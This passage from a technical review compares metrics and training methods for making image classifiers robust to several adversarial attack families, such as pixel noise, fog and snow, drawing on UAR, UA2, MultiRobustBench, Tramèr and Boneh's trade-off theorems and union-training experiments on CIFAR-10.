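The same ATA values serve as a reference for scoring other networks. The score for unforeseen attack robustness (UAR) divides a network M's accuracies under attack A by the best accuracies that training on A achieved:

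$$\text{UAR}(A,M) = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

For fog, the ATA values in the denominator add up to 85.8 + 83.8 + 79.0 + 68.4 + 67.9 + 64.7 = 449.6. A hypothetical network that scores 80%, 70%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 5% at the six fog budgets has accuracies that add up to 235, so its UAR for fog is 52.3. With the same six accuracies under ℓ∞ noise, where the ATA values add up to only 362.8, its UAR would be 64.8. The average accuracy is 39.2% in both cases, but it is a better result against noise because even specialized networks do badly against strong noise.

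A score of 100 means the network does as well overall as the specialized ones. Scores can exceed 100 because the ATA is only the best result from one type of network. Kang and colleagues recommend using the published ATA values as the reference for other types of network too, so that everyone divides by the same values.

Testing at six budgets reduces the risk that results at a single budget will mislead. In one experiment, training on ℓ∞ noise helped against weak ℓ2 noise and hurt against strong ℓ2 noise, so two researchers testing different narrow ranges could have reached opposite conclusions. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends plotting accuracy over a continuous range of budgets, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes testing at one fixed budget as fragile, because a failed attack can make a network look robust. RobustBench, a standard leaderboard for norm-bounded attacks,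 still reports accuracy at fixed ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets.

Testing at six budgets takes fairly little compute. On ImageNet-100, each test took about one hour on a single NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, while adversarially training one network took at least 192 V100 hours. Anyone who uses the published ATA values can skip the training.

mUAR is the mean of UAR over several attack families, all weighted equally. Kang and colleagues found that scores under the different norms are correlated with one another, as are scores under fog, snow and Gabor. An average over three norms and one weather attack therefore mostly measures robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

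UAR also gives the strongest budget more influence in some attack families than in others. A network that fails completely at the strongest noise budget loses at most 3.6 points of UAR compared with a specialized network, because the ATA there is only 12.9%. The same failure at the strongest fog budget lowers UAR by up to 14.4 points.

### The 2023 score, UA2

The 2023 version of the paper has nineteen attacks and a different score. Unforeseen adversarial accuracy, or UA2, is the plain average of a network's accuracies under eight core attacks, each at one budget:

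$$\text{UA2}(M) = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{A} \text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,M)$$

The core attacks are Snow, JPEG, Elastic, Gabor, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel. Wood overlays wood-like rings, Glitch shifts the color channels in horizontal bands, Kaleidoscope adds colored shapes, and Pixel makes the image blocky. Fog is in the code but is one of the eleven additional attacks, which Kaufmann and colleagues set aside for tuning defenses and for more complete tests. The UA2 score therefore includes Snow but not Fog.

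Each attack has a low, a medium and a high strength, and UA2 refers to medium strength unless labeled otherwise. For Snow on ImageNet, the medium budget is 15. Human raters labeled an average of 91.2% of the images correctly across the eight attacks, but the attacks are not necessarily equally hard for a network, and UA2 does not correct for such differences by dividing by an ATA.

One attack can therefore account for much of the score. A ResNet-50 trained on ℓ2 noise has a UA2 of 13.9, compared with 10.0 for one trained on ℓ∞ noise, and Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline. But the ℓ2-trained network scores 39.7% under JPEG, while the ℓ∞-trained network scores 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, they score 10.2% and 10.4% respectively, so the ℓ2-trained network's whole advantage comes from JPEG.

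UA2 and mUAR scores are not comparable. UA2 is an accuracy, while mUAR is a percentage of what specialized training can reach. A network that exactly matched the ATA values for ℓ∞ noise would have a UAR of 100 for that family but an average accuracy of only 60.5%. UA2 also uses one budget instead of six, leaves out norm-bounded attacks and, in its main form, covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The budget units have changed too. The fog budgets of 128 to 8192 became 0.3 to 0.7 in the new code, and the snow attack is different. This matters for union-trained models because some have only an mUAR score and others only a UA2 score.

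### The competitiveness ratio and MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, returned to comparing each network with a specialized one. Let P stand for one attack family at one budget, and K for the set of all such attacks in the test. With acc(M, P) for the network's accuracy and acc\*(P) for the best achievable accuracy, the competitiveness ratio has an average and a worst-case form:

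$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{100}{|K|} \sum_{P \in K} \frac{\text{acc}(M,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}, \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \cdot \min_{P \in K} \frac{\text{acc}(M,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

Nobody knows the true acc\*(P), so Dai and colleagues estimate it by training three ResNet-18 networks on the attack and averaging their accuracies. These networks are small, and a larger one can be more accurate.

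UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing, while the average ratio divides at each budget and then takes the mean. Every budget therefore counts equally, however hard it is. For the made-up network with accuracies from 80% down to 5%, and with the ATA values standing in for acc\*, the scores are:

| Score | Against fog | Against ℓ∞ noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| UAR | 52.3 | 64.8 |
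| Average competitiveness ratio | 48.6 | 56.5 |
| Worst-case competitiveness ratio | 7.7 | 24.9 |

Dai and colleagues object that the difficulty of each attack family can still bias mUAR. That seems overstated, because UAR already divides each family's accuracies by what training on that family achieves. The remaining difference is how the two scores weight strong and weak budgets within a family.

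Their objection to union accuracy is stronger. If one attack in the set is so strong that no network can beat random guessing against it, every network's union accuracy will be close to or below the guessing rate, which makes it of little use for comparing defenses. Dividing by acc\* corrects for this. But the worst-case ratio is based on the single attack that is worst for the network across all images, whereas an attacker can choose a different attack for each image. Networks A and B in the earlier ten-image example would get the same competitiveness ratios, and the same UAR and UA2 if the example's attacks were the test attacks, although B's union accuracy is twice A's. A developer worried about an attacker who can choose the attack for each image still needs to measure union accuracy.

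MultiRobustBench applied the ratios to 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks. It used nine attack types: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, StAdv, ReColor, Elastic, two forms of JPEG, and attacks bounded by LPIPS, which uses a neural network's internal features to measure how different two images look. Each type had 20 evenly spaced budgets, which made 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. The largest ℓ∞ budget was about 25/255, three times the usual training budget of 8/255.

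The best average ratio was 67.76, for a network trained on all three norms with the noise generator of Madaan and colleagues and extra data. The best worst-case ratio was 3.30. Since acc\* cannot exceed 100%, every defense had at most 3.3% accuracy under the attack where its ratio was lowest, which is worse than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to defend against. No network averaged above 38.48 against Elastic or above 50.35 against StAdv.

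This is a harsh test of union training because no entry had trained on all nine attack types. The network with the best average had trained for only 8.84% of the test conditions. The result shows how badly the defenses of 2023 failed against attacks they hadn't trained on, but it is much weaker evidence of how well union training works on the families it includes.

The rankings exclude fog and snow, though visitors to the site can view those scores separately. Dai and colleagues used only the attacks from Kang and colleagues' set that suited CIFAR-10. The site's fog budgets stop at 50, while the smallest in the ImageNet-100 calibration was 128. If the units are comparable on the smaller images, all of the site's fog attacks are mild.

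In December 2025, MultiRobustBench still ranked defenses only on CIFAR-10 and on the same nine attack types, which don't include fog or snow. The 2020 table that matches fog and snow budgets to pixel noise covers weather only on ImageNet-100, and there appears to be no newer one. A developer working with CIFAR-10 would first have to train networks against fog and snow to get ATA values for those attacks. A script in Kang and colleagues' published code can then pick the six budgets that best match ℓ∞ noise.

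## Why might robustness to one family cost robustness to another?

A network trained on two attack families usually resists each less well than a network trained on that family alone. One possible cause is that the families require different features, meaning image properties that a classifier can use to pick a label. If noise destroys the features that survive fog, and vice versa, no single network can rely on either set. Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that such a conflict is unavoidable for some simple artificial data. It is less clear that it explains the losses on photographs, because weak training attacks or too few training images could produce similar losses.

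### A task where no classifier resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh call two attack families mutually exclusive perturbations if no classifier can do better than guessing when its error is averaged over the two. With two equally common classes, every classifier then has an average error of at least 1/2.

Their data, which they took from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, has a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

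$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The strong feature $x_0$ usually equals the label. The other features are weak, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean only slightly on the label's side of zero. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of thousands predicts it reliably.

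Suppose d = 10,000, η = 0.02 (so α = 2), and $p_0$ = 97.7%. One classifier uses only the sign of $x_0$ and is right 97.7% of the time. Another uses only the sign of the sum of the weak features. For y = +1, that sum has a mean of 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so it is also positive 97.7% of the time.

Theorem 1 gives the attacker an ℓ1 budget of 2 or an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.04. The ℓ1 attacker can lower the sum by at most 2, from a mean of 200 to 198, which hardly matters. The ℓ∞ attacker lowers all 10,000 weak features by 0.04 each. The sum falls by 400, to a mean of −200, and the classifier is right only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature behaves the other way round. Noise of 0.04 cannot change its sign, but the ℓ1 attacker can spend the whole budget on turning a 1 into a −1. In percent:

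| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ noise (0.04) | ℓ1 noise (2) | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 48.9 |
| Sign of the weak features' sum | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 | 49.9 |

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on which norm limits the attacker's changes. Reversing the strong feature takes a perturbation of size 2 in any of the three norms, while reversing all the weak ones takes 0.04 in the ℓ∞ norm, 4 in the ℓ2 norm and 400 in the ℓ1 norm.

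Theorem 1 states that no other classifier does better, however cleverly it combines the features. The proof compares two attacked examples:

1. Take an example with label +1 and use ℓ∞ noise to reverse its weak features. The strong feature still points to +1, and the weak ones now point to −1.
2. Take an example with label −1 and use ℓ1 noise to reverse its strong feature. The strong feature now points to +1, and the weak ones still point to −1.

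The two results have exactly the same distribution but opposite correct labels, so a classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other. Let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1, and $p_{-+}$ the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. Then

$$\text{acc}_\infty = \tfrac12\,(1 + p_{+-} - p_{-+}), \qquad \text{acc}_1 = \tfrac12\,(1 + p_{-+} - p_{+-})$$

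The two accuracies add up to 1, so raising accuracy under one attack lowers it by the same amount under the other. More training data or a larger network would not help, because the bound follows from the distribution.

The result depends on the budgets. In the full version of their paper, Tramèr and Boneh keep α = 2 but cut the ℓ∞ budget to 1.5η, or 0.03 in the example, and raise the ℓ1 budget to 3. With these budgets, some classifier has a union accuracy of at least 65%. It multiplies the sign of the strong feature by 3 and adds a scaled sum of the weak features, which averages 4 in favor of the right label. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower that average by 6, to −2, but the strong feature's 3 usually makes up for it. The ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature's 3 to −3, but no lower because only the sign counts, and the weak features usually outweigh it. Cutting the ℓ∞ budget by a quarter thus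 makes resistance to both attacks possible, although an attacker who mixes the two kinds of noise in one example can still reduce any classifier to guessing.

### Rotations and translations

Theorem 2 replaces ℓ1 noise with small rotations and translations. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and draw $x_0$ from a normal distribution centered on y. The attacker can move values but cannot change them. Since the weak features are interchangeable, only the strong feature's final position matters. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction can put it in any of N = 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

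A classifier that relies on $x_0$ is robust to ℓ∞ noise but misses the feature when it moves. Ignoring all 49 places makes the classifier robust to the movement, but leaves it using only features that ℓ∞ noise can reverse.

To reuse the earlier proof, Tramèr and Boneh need a movement that makes the strong feature appear reversed. The attacker first hides $x_0$ at a random one of the N places, where it is hard to tell from the weak features around it. Those features vary so much that some of them happen to look like a strong feature with the wrong sign, and the attacker can move one of these into the place of $x_0$. The disguise is not perfect, but its flaws shrink as N grows, and the average error of any classifier is at least

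$$\frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

With 49 places, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has less than 10% error under the noise, and a different one has less than 10% error under the movements. But by a numerical estimate of the bound, any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) proves a related result for noise added on top of a spatial change, but only for linear classifiers in a simple statistical setting.

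### The losses on CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh stress that photographs are far more complicated than this data. They therefore trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, combined either with ℓ1 noise (a budget of about 7.8 on the 0-to-1 scale) or with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. Tramèr and Boneh report these accuracies, in percent:

| Families | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | Other family | Union |
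|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| | ℓ1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| | Average | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| | Max | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |
| ℓ∞ and rotations | ℓ∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| | Rotations only | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| | Average | 93.6 | 67.8 | 78.2 | 65.2 |
| | Max | 93.1 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 65.7 |

If a single network could match both specialists, its union accuracy could be as high as the lower of their two scores, which is 66.2% for ℓ∞ with ℓ1 and 71.0% for ℓ∞ with rotations. Max training reached 61.1% and 65.7%, about five points lower in each case.

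The five-point loss is much smaller than the theorems would suggest. The network trained only on ℓ1 noise scored 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks and 53.4% under ℓ∞ attacks. These scores add up to 119.6%, but under the conditions of Theorem 1 their sum could not exceed 100%. CIFAR-10 must therefore contain features that are robust to both kinds of noise, at least at these budgets.

The attacks exploit different weaknesses. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) reports that none of the ℓ1 adversarial examples it examined fell within the ℓ∞ budget, and none of the ℓ∞ examples fell within the ℓ1 budget. Families other than pixel noise can also conflict. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), robustness gained by training against Elastic warps transferred poorly to other attacks, and the training sometimes reduced robustness to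 them.

Some of the loss with rotations looks avoidable. A rotated CIFAR-10 image has black pixels in its corners. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a simple rule could use the rotation-trained network when such pixels appear and the ℓ∞-trained one otherwise. They calculate that this would give an average accuracy of about 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for average training. The union-trained network did not learn anything as accurate, which may reflect a weakness of the training method.

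No such rule could work on the artificial data of Theorem 1, where the two attacks produce identical results. On real images, attacks leave different traces, which Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) used in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* to build PROTECTOR, a defense that identifies the type of perturbation as part of classifying the image. It beat earlier adversarial training methods by more than 5% on the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, so at least part of their shortfall was not a fundamental limit.

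### Gradient masking on MNIST

The shortfall was much larger on MNIST. Networks trained against only ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2 noise scored 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% respectively under their own attacks, so a single network could in principle reach a union accuracy of 71.8%. Max training reached 52.4% and average training 49.9%. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of this gap to gradient masking.

The threshold that causes it sits in the first layer of the ℓ∞-trained network. Nearly all its filters had very small weights, but three had a single large one. Each of these three computes roughly

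$$\text{ReLU}(a\,(x - 0.3)) \quad \text{or} \quad \text{ReLU}(a\,(x - 0.7))$$

where x is a pixel's value, a is a constant and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a filter works like a switch that stays off until the pixel passes 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, so ℓ∞ noise with a budget of 0.3 can hardly ever flip a switch. Larger ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes to a few pixels can, but PGD gets no gradient from a switch that is off.

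The Boundary Attack works by trial and error, using only the network's final decisions, so it doesn't need the gradient. The ℓ∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack. The max-trained network had learned similar switches, and its accuracy was 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD and 59.7% under the Boundary Attack.

The network kept its switches during max training because its loss under ℓ1 and ℓ2 PGD was already low. Networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 noise alone learned a different solution and did become robust.

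Gradient masking does not seem to explain the five points lost on CIFAR-10. The max-trained network scored 63.1% under a gradient-based ℓ1 attack and 83.4% under one without gradients, so the gradients clearly helped the attacker.

### Fog and the frequency explanation

No published theorem appears to cover fog or snow, and in 2019 Tramèr and Boneh left the connection with ordinary image corruptions for future work. Extending the proof of Theorem 1 to fog would require showing that a noisy picture of one class and a foggy picture of another can be indistinguishable. That seems unlikely for real images, since haze and pixel noise look very different. A weaker trade-off between the two kinds of robustness is still possible if noise and fog damage different features.

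In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for why adversarial training can reduce robustness to fixed fog renderings. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies are fine detail. Fog mostly alters low frequencies, while random pixel noise affects all frequencies equally and so contains much more fine detail than a photograph. On this account, adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend on low frequencies, which fog disturbs.

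To test the idea, they also trained networks behind a filter that removed either the high frequencies (low-pass) or the low ones (high-pass). The table gives some of their accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent. Shot noise is a kind of random speckle, and AutoAugment applies a varied mixture of ordinary image transformations during training. None of these corruptions is optimized against the network.

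| Training | Clean | Fog | Snow | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 67.7 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 72.6 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4 | 81.9 | 86.9 | 74.5 |
| High-pass filter | 93.8 | 88.1 | 79.3 | 53.7 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 94.6 | 89.4 | 78.3 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on fog by 17 points and raised it on shot noise by 15, as the explanation predicts. The low-pass filter had smaller effects in the same directions. On ImageNet, the high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6%, while the low-pass filter cut it to 40.3%.

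The loss on fog is less striking given that clean accuracy fell by nine points. Accuracy on snow fell by less than three points, so whatever hurts the network in fog does not apply to weather in general. AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption in the table, which rules out a strict trade-off between fixed fog and random noise.

A more direct test by Yin and colleagues went against the explanation. They trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, which should have improved its accuracy on fog if frequency were what mattered. The network did become more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the thickest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not low frequencies, because most of the content of photographs is in the low frequencies.

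The separation between high-frequency noise and low-frequency fog also breaks down once an attacker optimizes the noise. PGD produced noise with a lot of fine detail against an ordinary network, but against an adversarially trained one the noise was concentrated in the low frequencies, much like a natural image. Resisting such attacks therefore requires some low-frequency features to be robust, although evidently not in a way that helps with fog.

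Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, changed the network's frequency preference itself. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows which pixels matter most, and split it into frequencies. An extra term in the training loss then rewarded the network for depending more on low frequencies or more on high ones. They combined this with adversarial training that used a one-step ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, and tested the networks on fixed fog:

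| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| Ordinary, pushed toward low frequencies | 93.1 | 86.6 |
| Adversarial | 84.8 | 63.0 |
| Adversarial, pushed toward high frequencies | 83.2 | 67.2 |
| Adversarial, pushed toward low frequencies | 79.9 | 56.6 |

The adversarially trained networks rank in the order the frequency explanation predicts. But pushing toward high frequencies recovered only about 4 of the 23 points lost, and results in both groups varied by about 4 points. Pushing toward low frequencies lowered clean accuracy by almost as much as accuracy on fog, and without adversarial training it did not lower accuracy on fog. A preference for low frequencies therefore cannot be the main reason adversarial training hurts performance in fog.

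The pattern may not carry over from one network to another. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the data set, the training method and the architecture.

None of these experiments used optimized fog. An attacker who controls every offset in the diamond-square algorithm can adjust the fine wisps as well as the large patches, so optimized fog may have different frequencies from fixed fog. Frequency is a reasonable partial explanation for why noise training hurts performance on fixed fog, but it gives little basis for predicting the effect of training on optimized fog and noise together.

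### Too little training data

A shortage of training images could cause the same losses of robustness without any conflict between features. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, both kinds of union-trained CIFAR-10 network reached 100% training accuracy, but the better one had a union accuracy of only 61.1% on test images. The networks were evidently large enough, and the training procedure could fit both families at once, but the networks generalized poorly to new images.

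Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorized their training images because they could not find features that resist both attacks. Another possibility is that such features exist but CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few to learn them from. Perfect training accuracy is consistent with both explanations, and a classifier can achieve it even on the data of Theorem 1. In the example with 10,000 weak features, two training examples are typically about 141 apart in the ℓ2 norm, while neither attack can move an example by much more than 4. A classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest training example would therefore resist every attack on the training set, but on new attacked examples it would do no better than guessing, on average.

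More data should narrow the gap between union-trained networks and specialists if too little data causes it, but some gap should remain if the features conflict. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide some recent evidence in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*. They trained small vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. They varied the number of training images, from 1,000 to 6,000 on MNIST and from 1,000 to 10,000 on CIFAR-10, and the amount of random noise added to the images. Robust accuracy was lower than with a single norm, but more images or less noise reduced both clean and robust error.

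Their theory, for a simplified transformer and artificial data, gives a rough idea of how much data is enough. With N training examples and a signal-to-noise ratio SNR, good generalization under weak attacks requires

$$N \cdot \text{SNR}^2 = \Omega(1)$$

so halving the signal-to-noise ratio calls for about four times as many examples. There is also a point beyond which data cannot help. Once the attack budget is as large as the signal itself, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%, whatever the size of the training set.

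The theory has little bearing on conflicts between families. It handles other norms by converting their budgets into a single ℓ2 budget, which can be up to √d times larger. This reduces several attack families to one, so the theory can't describe conflicts between them. The experiments are more relevant, but they used weak attacks, with an ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 of only 1% of the signal's strength, and at most a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how the gap between union training and single-norm training changes as the training set grows. Their results support collecting more data for union training, but they don't show that more data would let a union-trained network match the specialists. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of union-trained and specialist networks for fog combined with pixel noise, at any training set size.

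## How much robustness is lost on each family when weather and norm-bounded attacks are combined?

The closest thing to a direct measurement is a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues, though its fog and snow are fixed renderings, not optimized attacks. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on ℓ2 noise, ℓ∞ noise, fog and snow together and compared them with specialists, each trained on a single family. The max-trained network was 10 to 11 points less accurate than the specialists under noise and 28 to 30 points less accurate in fog and snow. Some of this loss seems to result from poor training and may be avoidable.

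### Losses on fixed weather and pixel noise

Every network in the comparison is a ResNet-18, a small standard architecture. The budget is 8/255 for ℓ∞ noise and 1.0 for ℓ2 noise, and the noise attack is PGD. The specialist in each row is the network trained on that row's family. These accuracies, in percent, come from the latest revision of the paper:

| Tested on | Ordinary training | Specialist | Max training | Average training |
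|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.25 | 80.73 to 87.57 | 69.88 | 66.20 |
| Fixed fog | 40.34 | 88.44 | 60.75 | 59.43 |
| Fixed snow | 32.07 | 82.69 | 53.04 | 49.60 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 0.00 | 48.01 | 37.40 | 31.04 |
| ℓ2 noise | 0.00 | 47.97 | 37.85 | 33.59 |

Both union-trained networks do much better than the ordinary one on all four families, but they lose 25 to 29 points of clean accuracy. With max training, the loss on weather is also larger in relative terms. The network keeps 78% of the specialist's accuracy under ℓ∞ noise and 79% under ℓ2 noise, compared with 69% in fog and 64% in snow.

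Two results suggest that the training itself went badly. First, average training should do best on mean accuracy, but it averages 43.4% over the four families, compared with 47.3% for max training. Second, the snow specialist, which never trained on fog, classified 61.5% of the foggy images correctly, slightly more than either network that had trained on fog as part of the union. Similarly, the fog specialist scored 48.6% on snow, only one point below the average-trained network.

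Much of the max-trained network's loss on weather seems to reflect a general loss of accuracy. In fog, it scores only nine points below its own clean accuracy. It trails the fog specialist by 27.7 points in fog, but it also trails by 17.7 points on clean images, where the specialist gets 87.6% right. In the same comparison for snow, the gap on clean images accounts for 11 of the 29.7 points.

Union training does not have to lower clean accuracy this much. Maini and colleagues' max-trained network reached 81.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images with the same ℓ∞ budget and three norms. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, max training on a union of ℓ2 noise, ℓ∞ noise, StAdv and ReColor, without weather, gave 84.3%, close to the 85.5% from training on ℓ∞ noise alone. Both experiments used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, half that of the 2021 tests, and the second used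 a bigger network. But the network that Xu and colleagues trained only on ℓ2 noise still reached 80.7% clean accuracy, so the larger budget alone is unlikely to explain a clean accuracy of 70%. A better-tuned run might therefore lose less robustness to weather too.

### Adding weather to a union of norms

Xu and colleagues also ran max and average training on the two kinds of noise without any weather, which makes it possible to separate the cost of combining norms from the cost of adding fog and snow. In addition to PGD, they tested with DeepFool, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and RayS, which uses only the network's final decisions. The accuracies are again in percent:

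| Attack | Specialist | Max, noise only | Max, noise and weather | Average, noise only | Average, noise and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 48.01 | 42.43 | 37.40 | 40.30 | 31.04 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 47.97 | 44.13 | 37.85 | 43.21 | 33.59 |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ | 54.80 | 49.50 | 48.40 | 49.00 | 40.20 |
| DeepFool, ℓ2 | 56.40 | 50.80 | 53.50 | 49.50 | 44.40 |
| RayS, ℓ∞ | 46.50 | 43.40 | 43.57 | 43.21 | 31.01 |
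| RayS, ℓ2 | 54.40 | 51.67 | 53.43 | 54.50 | 40.23 |

Under PGD, the max-trained network lost 5.6 points on ℓ∞ noise and 3.8 on ℓ2 noise when the two norms were combined. Tramèr and Boneh's max-trained network had similar losses, 5.3 points on ℓ∞ noise and 3.7 on ℓ1 noise. With fog and snow added, the network lost another 5.0 points on ℓ∞ noise and 6.3 on ℓ2 noise, so roughly half of its total loss on noise came from the weather.

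The other two attacks, DeepFool and RayS, do not confirm the second loss. Under them, adding weather changed the max-trained network's accuracy by between −1.1 and +2.7 points. PGD deserves more weight because it lowers the accuracy of both max-trained networks the most. But PGD apparently missed some harmful noise, since the ℓ∞ specialist scores 48.0% under PGD and 46.5% under RayS. The noise-only network's true robust accuracy may also be lower than its PGD scores, in which case adding weather reduced accuracy by less than five or six points.

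Adding fog and snow to average training lowered accuracy under all six attacks, by 5 to 14 points, and lowered clean accuracy from 71.9% to 66.2%. With max training, clean accuracy hardly changed (from 70.0% to 69.9%). One likely reason for the difference is that the added families halve the share of noise in average training's loss. In max training, the version of an image with the highest loss is probably a noisy one most of the time, so adding fog and snow changes the training less.

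Neglect of the weather images could also help explain why max training gives so little robustness to weather, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Half of average training's loss comes from foggy and snowy images, yet it did slightly worse than max training on both.

### What noise training alone does in fog

Combining the two families is difficult partly because training against norm-bounded attacks lowers accuracy in fog. The ordinary network classified 40.3% of the foggy images correctly, compared with 16.8% for the ℓ∞ specialist and 20.9% for the ℓ2 specialist. Clean accuracy also fell, by about 14 points, but the ℓ∞ specialist lost 23.5 points in fog, from a much lower starting point. Accuracy in snow hardly changed, going from 32.1% to 34.4% with ℓ∞ training and to 30.6% with ℓ2 training. Yin and colleagues had found the same contrast between fog and snow in 2019.

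Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, found that ℓ∞ training does similar harm under distortions other than weather. They applied six distortions (elastic deformation, occlusion, random noise, waves, reduced color saturation and blur) to five sets of photographs, setting the strength of each so that it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points. Adversarial training generally made the drop larger and in some cases, such as occlusion on pictures of birds, doubled it.

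Gulshad and colleagues also report that training on natural distortions helps against adversarial noise. This seems to contradict the 2021 results of Xu and colleagues, whose networks trained specifically for fog or snow scored at most 0.3% under PGD. The difference is probably due to noise strength. Gulshad and colleagues chose an attack that lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by only 10 points, while PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of the ordinary network in the 2021 study to zero. Training on distorted images may help against very weak noise but give no protection at the usual perturbation budgets.

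For a developer who already trains against ℓ∞ noise, switching to the max-trained network looks better than it does in the comparison with four specialists. Compared with the ℓ∞ specialist, the max-trained network is 10.6 points less accurate under ℓ∞ noise and 11.4 points less accurate on clean images, but 43.9 points more accurate in fog, 18.6 in snow and 2.3 under ℓ2 noise. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends largely on how often the system will operate in fog, because the lower clean accuracy affects every ordinary image.

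### The limits of fixed renderings

The greatest weakness of the 2021 study is that its weather is fixed, so a network can easily learn to handle it in training. The fog specialist is slightly more accurate on foggy images (88.4%) than on clean ones (87.6%), and the snow specialist is more accurate on snowy images (82.7%) than on clean ones (80.8%). The ImageNet-100 calibration by Kang and colleagues showed that optimized fog is harder, even for specialists.

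The 28 to 30 points lost on weather therefore measure how much worse a union-trained network recognizes pictures behind a familiar distortion, not how much easier it is to fool with fog. The loss under optimized weather could be smaller, because a specialist would have less accuracy to lose, or larger, because the network would have to handle every fog pattern the attacker can produce while also resisting noise.

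Some evidence suggests that training with unoptimized weather helps against optimized weather. *Distracting Downpour* (2023) added random snow to half or all of one of the training sets for RAFT, a network that estimates how each point in a video moves from one frame to the next. This made RAFT more robust in tests that included both random and optimized weather, without reducing its quality on unaltered video. But the task was motion estimation rather than classification, and the training did not include adversarial noise, so the result provides little evidence about how much robustness is lost when weather and norm-bounded attacks are combined.

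### A gate over specialist networks

Xu and colleagues trained the max and average networks as baselines for their own method, Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE). MoRE keeps the specialists as separate networks, called experts, and adds another network, the gate, that decides how much each expert counts for a given image. If $E_i(x)$ is the list of class scores from expert i and g(x) is the output of the gate, the combined scores are

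$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,E_i(x), \qquad w = \mathrm{softmax}(g(x))$$

The softmax function turns the gate's outputs into positive weights that add up to 1.

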